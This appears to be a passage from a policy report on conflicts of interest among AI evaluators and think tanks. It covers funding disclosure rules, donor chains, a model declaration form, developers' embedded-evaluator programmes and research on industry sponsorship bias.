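That search often ends at an intermediary. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. The charity reports the grants on its return but does not have to link each one to the donor who recommended it. A wealthy donor can also give through a private company, which files no Form 990.

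### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Bidders for EU contracts sign a declaration that no ground for exclusion applies to them. The EU's Financial Regulation, which governs spending from its budget, also has rules on "professional conflicting interests". A bidder has such an interest if its past or current work affects its ability to do the job independently and impartially. That definition easily covers an evaluator that has an AI developer as a client. It fits a donation from a developer's shareholder less well, because receiving a donation is not obviously a professional activity.

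According to the European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*, the EU tightened these rules after an inquiry into a contract that the Commission gave an investment management company to study a field where the company had business interests. The Ombudsman also notes that the Commission publishes the declarations of experts who advise it through its expert groups.

The AI Act's scientific panel, which advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models, follows the same approach. Its members must be independent of AI developers and publicly declare their interests. If a member worked for an evaluator that had won a contract from the AI Office, anyone could read the member's declaration. The evaluator's own declaration as a bidder could stay unpublished in the Commission's files, even though its contract might affect how the office tests models more than one expert's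 advice would.

The EU Transparency Register covers groups that try to influence EU policy, and many must register to meet senior officials. Registered think tanks that do not represent commercial interests must publish their budget, their main types of funding, and the name of any contributor whose money exceeds both €10,000 and 10% of their total budget.

Because the disclosure threshold is a percentage of an organisation's budget, large organisations can leave large donors unnamed. A think tank with a budget of €500,000 must name anyone who gives more than €50,000, but one with a budget of €20 million could take €1.9 million from a developer without naming it. An evaluator that only tests models and does not try to influence policy may have no reason to register.

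In the United Kingdom, the Procurement Act requires the department, not the supplier, to assess conflicts of interest. Officials must look for personal, professional and financial interests among ministers and people acting for the department, and record what they will do about any they find. They must also deal with situations where a reasonable person might wrongly suspect a conflict. Officials must prepare the assessment before the first formal notice and keep it up to date.

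This guards against an official favouring a friend's company. A department that wants to know about an evaluator's income from developers has to ask in its tender documents. Asking is even more important for smaller contracts that fall below the Act's threshold, as the £64,000 review of UK AISI's risk methods would, because no formal assessment will prompt anyone to do it.

### What organisations publish by choice

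Some think tanks go further than the law requires. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) takes no money from for-profit organisations and relies on philanthropic organisations and individual donors. It also refuses money that it believes might compromise its independence. Outsiders can easily understand and check the ban on company money, but the refusal of compromising money depends on the institute's own judgement. An individual donor may also own shares in an AI developer.

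An official can learn more from a published list of donors than from a general promise of independence. The Quincy Institute scores fifty leading American think tanks from zero to five stars on how open they are about their donors. Its scorers consider whether a think tank:

- publishes a list of donors;
- names everyone on it who gave $10,000 or more;
- updates it every year;
- gives exact amounts, which earn two stars, or at least sorts donors into four or more ranges, which earns one.

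Nine think tanks scored four or five stars, 23 scored lower but gave some information, and 18 scored zero. Even a published list of donors can leave out a lot. The Brookings Institution took just under $4 million from nine anonymous sources in 2023. It sometimes lets foundations and individuals give anonymously, but not companies or governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' top category for corporate members starts at $100,000, so readers cannot tell whether a company in it gave that amount or far more.

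The scores measure openness, so a high score should not reassure anyone that a think tank is independent. The Berggruen Institute is among the most transparent in the study, but all its money comes from one donor. This openness helps because an official can see the dependence immediately.

The institute's data also show that foreign governments and the organisations they own gave the fifty think tanks more than $110 million over five years, led by the United Arab Emirates with $16.7 million and the United Kingdom with $15.5 million. The Atlantic Council received the most, at $20.8 million. Large defence companies gave at least $34.7 million. These totals are probably low, because the researchers used the lowest figure when a think tank published only a range, and they could not count undisclosed donations.

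Transparify rated think tanks around the world on how open they were about their funding, but its ratings last appeared in 2018. The *Who Funds You?* project grades British think tanks from A to E. Ratings like these are a quick first check, but many AI evaluators are too new or too specialised to appear in them.

Funders' records can fill some of the gaps in what a partner declares. Coefficient Giving's public database lets outsiders add up its gifts to RAND, including those whose detailed use RAND's president could decide. An official should search such databases even when a partner has supplied its own list, because either source may omit a gift that the other includes. The databases rarely show how the recipient spent unrestricted money.

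Evaluators have also begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce, produced AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. A government could ask bidders to follow AEF-1 or explain where they do not. Officials would then not have to write their own terms for each contract, and a small evaluator could cite the standard when a developer wanted more control over publication.

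An evaluator with something to hide can decline to adopt a voluntary standard. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure, standard terms of engagement for AI auditors so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient one, and an oversight body that could revoke auditors' accreditation. Until measures like these exist, a government contract is one of the few ways to make an evaluator's promises enforceable.

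### What the rules miss

Computing credits can be worth more than a cash grant, but they often do not look like income. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator $1 million in prepaid access to its models. The instructions for Form 990 exclude donated services and the free use of equipment from contributions, so the gift may not appear among the evaluator's donations. A donor list that counts only cash would also omit it. If an official asked the evaluator who funds it, an honest answer could therefore leave out its largest supporter.

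Access to an unreleased model is even harder to record in accounts, because it may cost the developer little and have no market price, even when an evaluator depends on it. A declaration needs to cover the terms of access as well as its value, particularly whether the developer can end access without giving a reason and whether it can delay the results.

None of the rules in the table generally requires a partner to report what its donors own. A foundation with no commercial business may still get its money from someone whose fortune depends partly on an AI company. The partner may not know the size of the holding, and the donor may prefer not to disclose it. The partner can still report what it knows, and officials can look for the rest.

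Intermediaries can hide a tie without anyone making a false statement. A developer's founder might give $2 million to a donor-advised fund, which gives $1 million to a research charity, which gives $300,000 to an evaluator. The evaluator can truthfully name the charity as its funder, and the charity can name the fund, but an official who checks only those declarations would not learn of the founder's gift.

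Ordinary administrative arrangements can also make money hard to trace. IAPS is part of Rethink Priorities, a larger nonprofit that acts as its fiscal sponsor, providing its legal and administrative home. Rethink Priorities discloses the relationship on IAPS's website, but a sponsored project normally has no Form 990 of its own. An official who searched only for the project's name could wrongly conclude that no filing covered it.

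### A model declaration form

The form below is a draft written for this report, and no government has adopted it. It is meant for every partner, including unpaid ones. Officials should send the same version to every candidate before they choose.

The form sets a low threshold for declaring money from ordinary funders, but requires every payment from a developer to be declared, because a small consulting fee from the company being tested may matter more than a large grant from a health charity. A university could answer question 2 for only the department doing the work, but should answer the questions about developers for the whole institution. A nonprofit with a dozen funders could probably complete the form in a day or two.

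If NIST had sent this form to RAND in November 2023, RAND would have disclosed the $32.5 million that Open Philanthropy gave it that year (question 2), Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic (question 7) and Jason Matheny's seat on the company's trust (question 9). NIST could still have chosen RAND, but it would have known which funding and ties it had to explain.

On the form, "developer" includes a developer's parent company and any cloud or chip company that has invested in it. Unless otherwise stated, answers cover the past three years and anything now agreed or under discussion. A senior manager signs the form, marks any answers that contain commercial secrets, and promises to report changes within 14 days.

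1. **Organisation.** What is your legal name? Name any parent organisation or fiscal sponsor, and every subcontractor that would work on this project. Each subcontractor must complete its own form.
2. **Funders.** What was your total income in each year? Name every funder, including governments, that gave you more than $10,000 in a year, with the amount and purpose.
3. **Payments from developers.** What fees, grants, donations or travel costs have you received from a developer? Include payments of any size.
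4. **Goods and services.** Which developers have given you computing credits, free or discounted use of models, equipment, data or staff time? Estimate what each would have cost you.
5. **Access.** Which developers give you access to models or information that the public cannot get? Can they end that access at will, or delay, change or block what you publish?
6. **Intermediaries.** If any money in question 2 reached you through another organisation or a donor-advised fund, who originally provided it? If you do not know, whom did you ask?
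7. **Funders' interests.** To your knowledge, does any funder in question 2, or any person who provided its money, own part of a developer or help to run one?
8. **Your own investments.** Do your organisation, its board members, its senior managers, the project staff or members of their households hold shares, options or other financial interests in a developer? You may leave out widely diversified funds.
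9. **Jobs and positions.** Which of these people have worked for, advised or helped to govern a developer or this agency, paid or unpaid? Include anyone now discussing a job with either.
10. **Influence on this project.** Did your organisation help to write the requirements, policy or tests behind this project? Do you have other clients or projects that could gain or lose from its results?

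## Finding conflicts in funding, shareholdings, paid work and staff

A completed declaration lists a partner's ties, but the official still has to judge how each one might affect the work. A $200,000 grant from a developer matters little if the partner is translating safety guidance, but a great deal if it is testing that developer's newest model. The official also has to look for ties the partner left out or didn't know about.

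### Three ways a tie can matter

The three classes of organisational conflict in US procurement law (biased ground rules, impaired objectivity and unequal access to information) are also useful for grants and unpaid partnerships.

Biased ground rules could arise if NIST paid an evaluator to write guidance on testing AI agents, and the guidance recommended software that only the evaluator sells. In the next competition, rivals would have to license the software or explain why they had not. The evaluator may sincerely think its software is the best, since people tend to recommend methods they know. The official looks for this kind of conflict by comparing what a partner will write with what it sells or hopes to sell.

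A partner's work for other clients can bias its findings. A health ministry might ask a consultancy whether chatbots give patients safe advice. If the consultancy is also paid to install one of those chatbots in hospitals, it could lose customers by giving an unfavourable report. An evaluator that checks a safeguard it helped design has a similar conflict even if no developer pays it, because a failure would reflect badly on its earlier work.

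Unequal access to information is unfair to other bidders. An evaluator that helps the American centre run its tests may learn which attacks worry officials most and what they plan to buy next year, and could then write a better bid than an equally able rival. This can happen even if its findings are honest, and its list of funders would not reveal the problem, so the official has to look at its earlier government work.

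One organisation can raise all three concerns, as RAND did in 2023 through its work on President Biden's executive order and Jason Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust.

### From a shareholder to a think tank

Indirect ties are harder to judge. A donor may own shares in a developer and fund a think tank that advises the government on rules for that developer. The think tank can truthfully say it takes no money from AI companies.

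In the best-known example, Dustin Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He and his wife also largely funded Open Philanthropy, which supported RAND. RAND researchers contributed to the order that put reporting duties on companies like Anthropic.

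An official can check each link in such a chain, starting with the size of the donor's stake. Moskovitz's stake was reportedly worth about $500 million by 2025, which is a lot of money but a small part of a fortune that came mainly from Facebook. He had less financial reason to steer a think tank than a founder whose whole wealth was in one AI company.

The official should also find out who recommended the grant. A member of Anthropic's board recommended the 2023 AI gifts to RAND. Under the current policy of the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, the legal team reviews conflicts that grant staff disclose. It may inform the other people who approve the grant, require an independent reviewer or remove the staff member from the grant decision. These steps can address an employee's ties but not the main donor's shares.

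A think tank's advice may not reveal whether it has a conflict of interest. A reporting rule, for example, takes up staff time at Anthropic but may burden a smaller rival more. It's not obvious whether that advantage would outweigh the burden on Anthropic, and a think tank could recommend the rule for reasons unrelated to either.

In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, the Examiner reported. He no longer gains personally if the shares rise, but the charity does for as long as it holds them. A 10% rise in a $500 million holding would add $50 million to what the charity can give away, slightly more than the $48.5 million that RAND received in seven gifts from 2023 to 2025. Organisations that hope for grants from the charity therefore still have an indirect interest in Anthropic's success. Selling the shares and putting the money in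 a broad investment fund would largely remove that interest.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) expects people to cite such transfers as a defence. He doubts that putting a charity between investors and evaluators ends the investors' influence, and asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity had a name like "Carboniferous Giving".

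The oil comparison shows how the arrangement looks, but it is less useful for judging what the donor wants. An oil investor who paid for research on the dangers of oil would seem to be working against the investment, and much of the AI research that Coefficient Giving funds is about the dangers of AI. But warnings about AI could help a developer known for caution, especially if they led to rules that its rivals found harder to meet.

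An official has good reason to record the whole chain in the file, even though it doesn't prove bias. A recommendation that favoured Anthropic over its competitors without a convincing argument would be better evidence of bias.

### Calculating dependence

A donor has more power over a partner that could not manage without the money. The simplest measure is:

Dependence = money from one source ÷ the partner's total income over the same period

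In 2023, Open Philanthropy made two emerging-technology gifts to RAND, of $5.5 million and $10.5 million. Together they equalled about 4% of RAND's annual income of roughly $400 million. A biosecurity gift that year brought the total to about 8%, an amount RAND as a whole could have lost and still kept operating.

A grant can be a small share of an organisation's budget but a large share of the budget of one centre within it. In August 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. That would be 1.5% of a $400 million budget for the whole organisation, but 40% of the centre's budget if the centre spent $15 million a year (an invented figure). An official who plans to work with one centre should ask for that centre's accounts.

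Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded, is a clearer case. Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all its funding at the time, according to the Examiner. Georgetown has many other sources of income, so calculating Open Philanthropy's share of the whole university's funding would have hidden CSET's reliance on it.

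| Organisation | Source of money | Amount | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2023 | Open Philanthropy, emerging technology | $16 million | About 4% |
| RAND, 2023 | Open Philanthropy, all gifts | $32.5 million | About 8% |
| CSET, 2019–2021 | Open Philanthropy | $97 million | Almost all |
| Transluce, 2025 | Anthropic employees | – | 32% |
| Transluce, 2025 | OpenAI employees | – | 6% |

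Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that it received no revenue from developers as organisations in 2025, but that 38% came from the personal holdings of people who worked for two of them. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce does not accept money that would give a funder editorial control.

Few organisations publish anything as useful as these percentages, but the definition behind them is narrow. Transluce counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they gave. The 32% would therefore exclude a gift from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier with a large shareholding, or a grant from a foundation whose main donor had invested in the company.

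How freely a partner can spend the money also matters. Much of RAND's government income pays for agreed projects, but Matheny could spend Open Philanthropy's gifts as he chose. The gifts were probably much more than 4% of the money he controlled.

The official can also ask how long the partner could keep its staff if its largest funder left. An evaluator that gets half its income from one donor but has two years' spending in savings may find it easier to offend that donor than an evaluator that gets a quarter of its income from one donor and has no savings. A large payment from a grant that covers several years can make a partner look dependent in one year and independent in the next, so three years of accounts give a fairer picture.

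### Staff on loan and fellows

Some think tank staff work temporarily inside the government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets US federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks, which usually keep paying their salaries. Agencies use these assignments to fill posts that need rare skills.

While working in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, Matheny used the act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, who directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. The Examiner obtained documents about his loan to the White House under the Freedom of Information Act. The newspaper called Buchanan's part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China one of his main achievements there. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls.

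Senator Ted Cruz wrote to several agencies about such loans in 2024. He argued that there were "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the act to hire AI experts.

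The payment records partly support Buchanan. Georgetown paid his salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy did not pay for his White House work. Anthropic and Buchanan both supported limits on chip sales to China, but this is weak evidence of influence, because people can support those limits for national security reasons without caring about Anthropic.

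Still, Buchanan was on leave from a university where his research centre relied on one funder. US conflict of interest law covers people on loan and generally bars them from matters that would directly affect their home employer's finances. That bar does not extend to companies in which the employer's donors have invested. A reasonable outsider could therefore see a conflict in a loan that broke no rule. The agency could reduce the suspicion by recording who funds the specialist's home institution and who picked the specialist, since in this case a former director of CSET had recruited from CSET.

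Fellowships may also create conflicts of interest. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people in federal agencies and Washington think tanks, including RAND, to work on AI. In a September 2024 letter to RAND from the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz wrote that Open Philanthropy funded Horizon and that Matheny sat on Horizon's board. Cruz was wrong about Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust, but for the Horizon board he cited a web page that his staff had checked the same day.

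An agency might ask a Horizon fellow to help choose between RAND and another bidder. The fellow would owe the placement to an organisation that shared a funder with RAND and had RAND's chief executive on its board. None of this would appear in the fellow's shareholdings or RAND's list of donors. The simplest precaution is to give the task to someone else.

Officials can also overlook fellows who work at a partner but are paid by someone else. The model declaration form covers staff time that developers donate, but not a researcher whose salary comes from a separate nonprofit. Officials should ask partners to name any project staff paid by another organisation.

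### Past jobs and job offers

AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, has a checklist question on whether any staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that a person could answer "no" after leaving the developer a week earlier, or while considering a job offer from it. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats a competing interest as relevant for 48 months.

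Bak-Coleman found that one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job while assessing the company, and that a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. METR disclosed the job talks, even though it could answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. The researcher's previous job at OpenAI did not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.

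AEF-1 also tells evaluators to disclose potential conflicts in general, so a careful evaluator would disclose more than the checklist covers. But evaluators must decide for themselves what counts as a conflict. Bak-Coleman is right that specific questions about recent and future jobs would work better, and they would take only a few minutes to answer.

A current job offer from a developer is usually a more serious problem than a past job there, because the developer can still withdraw the offer. Someone who left a developer on good terms may trust former colleagues too much, while someone who resigned in protest may be too ready to believe the worst. The official should ask when the person left, whether they still hold shares or are owed deferred pay, and whether they worked on the system being tested.

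Governments do not always keep track of their former staff. The European Ombudsman examined how 15 EU agencies handled staff moves to the private sector. Seven of them had rules for departing board members, and four checked whether former staff obeyed limits on their new work, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman urges EU agencies to close revolving door gaps in conflict policies* (2026). EU staff must report any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving, but an agency that does not follow up may not notice when a former employee joins a bidder. These findings cover EU agencies and not the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

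### The EU's AI envoy

Some governments appoint individual advisers who keep their posts in industry. In June 2026 the European Commission chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, to advise it on industrial uses of AI, according to Haeck's *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (2026). Centre-left members of the European Parliament questioned the choice within days, Euronews reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026).

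Transparency International EU and three other campaign groups wrote to the Commission that month. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), a press release from Transparency International EU, lists three of Snabe's positions that concerned the four groups. He chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has large interests in AI. He also sits on the boards of Bloom Energy, which provides on-site power for data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry. A researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, one of the four, said Snabe also owned AI shares worth millions of euros.

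These positions could create different conflicts of interest. Siemens could gain or lose from rules on AI in factories. Bloom Energy could benefit if Europe built more data centres, whichever company's models ran in them. An official who searched only for ties to AI developers would miss that interest. Temasek's holdings are so broad that many decisions on digital policy could affect at least one of them.

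The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September, while the campaigners were still waiting for the Commission's reply. The case, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (European Ombudsman, 2026), concerns whether the Commission followed its own rules, including those on special advisers. Opening the inquiry did not mean the Ombudsman had found a breach.

The campaigners want the Commission to cancel the appointment. Choosing an adviser who has run large industrial companies is reasonable, since few academics or officials know as much about how factories adopt new technology. But an envoy may influence policy through private conversations that outsiders cannot check, whereas an evaluator can publish a method and results. The Commission therefore has more reason to state in advance which subjects such an adviser will avoid.

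### Evaluators inside developers

Some evaluators work for governments and developers at the same time. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) lists SecureBio, METR and the consultancy Accenture among the company's evaluators. SecureBio also builds tests for the American centre and the EU AI Office. If the AI Office used those tests on an Anthropic model, SecureBio would be helping a regulator assess Anthropic while also working with the company.

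Anthropic gave six METR staff workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their published conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. In November, OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

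Three of these agreements differ in length and in what the developer can keep out of the published report:

| Evaluator | Developer | Team and period | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo needs confirmation or its own proof before using what employees tell it |
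| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

These limits affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list important evidence it had been unable to discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

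Apollo Research may also tell the public about the limits on its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this permission an essential part of Apollo's agreement. Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), do not let OpenAI demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. SecureBio has a similar rule for all its assessments of developers' models.

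Transluce has less freedom. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on its requests for more access, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can publicly report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

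An official who wants to hire one of these evaluators should read its agreement with the developer. An evaluator that knows of a serious flaw in an internal model may be unable to publish it, so the official needs to know whether the evaluator could at least tell the government. The agreement should also say whether the developer can end access early, and for what reasons.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers control the terms whether they pay evaluators or only invite them in. The pilots mostly support this, although the evaluators won the right to describe the limits on their work. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the co-authors, welcomed the congressional letter to NIST in 2023. The paper also calls for governments to support evaluation of AI products in everyday use as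 well as of frontier models, which could benefit some of the co-authors' organisations.

An evaluator that refuses payment from an AI company can still have a conflict of interest. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. But 38% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, so it still relies heavily on people whose employers it may assess. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay. Fees can make an evaluator less dependent on donors, but can also make it dependent on a few customers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that small assessors are especially vulnerable to dependence on a few customers.

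Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not be owned or governed by developers, or have other significant business with them. The last condition could be hard for a large consultancy to meet. An official considering Accenture would need to know what other work it does for Anthropic, and whether it earns money by helping clients use Anthropic's models.

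Ties to a developer's competitors can also create conflicts, as Goodfire's case shows. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses models for Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A government that asked Goodfire to compare the two developers' models would have to consider the interests of both an investor and a possible buyer. The investment does not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and declining such a large offer is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Even so, Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work for OpenAI looked much like ordinary contract work, because the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

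Personal relationships are harder to record on a disclosure form. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standard for accountants, who cannot normally audit people they have lived with or dated.

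Applying that standard to every AI evaluator could leave governments with very few experts, because the field is small and many of its members know one another. Applying it to individuals is more realistic. METR could still assess a company if it excluded any staff member whose partner or housemate works there. Bak-Coleman quotes METR's sensible general test for its own conflicts, in which staff write down the full details of a tie and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. An official can use the same test, preferably with a colleague who doesn't know the partner.

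### Whether shared beliefs are a conflict

Critics of organisations in this field often object to their links with effective altruism and their focus on catastrophic risk, as well as their funding. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "industry and ideological capture" of independent evaluation.

An evaluator's beliefs affect which dangers they look for. A team that worries mainly about AI escaping human control may give little thought to a chatbot that denies people benefits they are owed. Conviction can also distort judgement as much as a fee can. The risk is greater when the funder, the evaluator and the official who reads the report share the same view, because none of them is likely to question its assumptions.

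Everyone who knows enough to test an AI model has opinions about AI. Bak-Coleman calls claims that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank claims", but that is as much a prior view as the fear he criticises. If belief in catastrophic risk disqualified an evaluator, confident disbelief should too, and few experts would be left. A person can sell shares or step back from a project, but cannot set aside a belief for the length of a contract. Asking bidders about their beliefs would also give politicians an easy way to exclude people they dislike, as critics of the White House's removal of Collin Burns might point out.

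On balance, shared beliefs should not count as a conflict of interest on their own, but officials should still plan for the bias they can cause. The government can choose which risks to test rather than leaving that choice to the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues similarly propose that evaluators should not decide which risks need regulation. The government can also have the evaluator write down, before testing, what result would be reassuring. The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to use several evaluators with different viewpoints and let them explain where they disagree, which would be a good rule for governments too.

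A belief becomes more like an interest when someone would lose a job or a grant by changing it. An institute that exists to study catastrophic AI risk could lose its funding if it concluded that the risk was small, just as a company that sells bias audits could lose customers if it found little bias. People should declare grants, fellowships and job offers, whatever their beliefs.

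## Evidence on whether funding biases research and whether disclosure helps

In medicine, company-funded research favours the company's product more often than other research does. Disclosing the funding does not reliably fix this. In experiments, disclosure made advisers more biased when they could not avoid a conflict of interest, but led many to refuse the conflict when they had the choice. Few studies have tested either point on AI research, so officials have to judge which findings from other fields apply to their partners.

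### Sponsored studies of drugs and devices

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. These are the main results from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017):

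| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms comes from four papers, and its confidence interval is too wide to show a difference in either direction. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results on whether products work and low for conclusions.

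The sponsored studies assigned patients to groups at random about as well as other studies did, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. An official who checked only for standard flaws in method would therefore probably miss the bias. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often, so it helps to read the results before the summary.

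The link between industry funding and favourable findings varies by field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical research, counted eleven earlier studies of sponsorship in surgery, of which five found a link and six did not. The link looks stronger for drinks. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 papers on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had funded the study than when the study had no industry funding.

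### Selection and influence

These comparisons do not show that money changed anyone's findings. A drug company may mainly sponsor trials of drugs it already has good reason to think will work, and a donor may choose a think tank because the two already agree. Such selection differs from influence, which means that the same researchers would have reported something different without the money. To separate the two, a study has to compare research on the same question paid for by different funders, or follow the same researchers before and after a payment.

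Oostrom (2024) took the first approach in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, using trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different funders had tested the same drugs against each other. For example, the drug company Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with a rival's drug, Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker was a sponsor than when the same drug was tested against the same alternatives without its maker's funding.

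Oostrom also found that companies tested more effective drugs and chose weaker drugs to compare them with. A simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials therefore mixes the effects of this selection with the sponsor's influence on the results.

Most of the 49% gap came from decisions about what to publish. Trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Differences in dose, trial length and patients explained little of it. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to leave disappointing results unpublished.

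Adda, Decker and Ottaviani found that late-stage trials by drug companies produce more statistically significant results than one would expect, partly for the innocent reason that companies drop drugs that do badly in early trials. Dropping these drugs explained almost all the excess among large companies, but not among small ones.

Selective publication could be a bigger problem in AI than in drug research, because some AI tests take hours while a drug trial can take years. A developer could commission ten honest evaluations and publish only the four that suited it. Even if all four reports were accurate and named their funder, an official who read them would not know about the other six. So it is worth asking a partner how many similar tests it has run for a developer and how many of those it published.

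Funders can also influence which questions researchers study. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of them examined lack of exercise as a cause of poor health, and 10% examined highly processed food. Even if every project was sound, together they could give a misleading picture of what causes poor health. Similarly, an AI developer could fund careful work on the risks that are least awkward for it.

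### Nonprofits and think tanks

The most relevant evidence for an official who consults think tanks comes from comments on proposed US regulations. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants from the charitable foundations of large companies. In the year after a grant, a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the donor company had also commented on. Their comments were also more similar than at other times. The study compares each pair of company and nonprofit with itself over time, so long-standing agreement between them cannot explain the pattern.

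Selection could still explain part of it, if companies give money just when a nonprofit happens to agree with them on a coming rule. Bertrand and colleagues accept this but doubt that companies could often time their gifts so precisely. The harm to the official is similar either way, because two comments that look independent seem to confirm each other although one commenter has paid the other. Agencies' explanations of their final rules were also closer to a company's comment when a nonprofit it had recently funded had commented too. An official who knew about the grant could give the nonprofit's comment less weight.

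For think tanks, the evidence is mostly testimony. The Quincy Institute cites interviews that Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas held with dozens of current and former staff of think tanks that work on nuclear weapons, and with people who manage grants to them. Some described censoring themselves, and one grant manager said that recipients know they "might not be funded next time around if they're very disloyal". The interviews are good evidence that think tanks feel pressure to please funders, but they cannot show how much that pressure changes what think tanks publish. All 45 think tanks in the sample took money from nuclear contractors or from governments with a stake in nuclear weapons, so there were none without such funding to compare them with.

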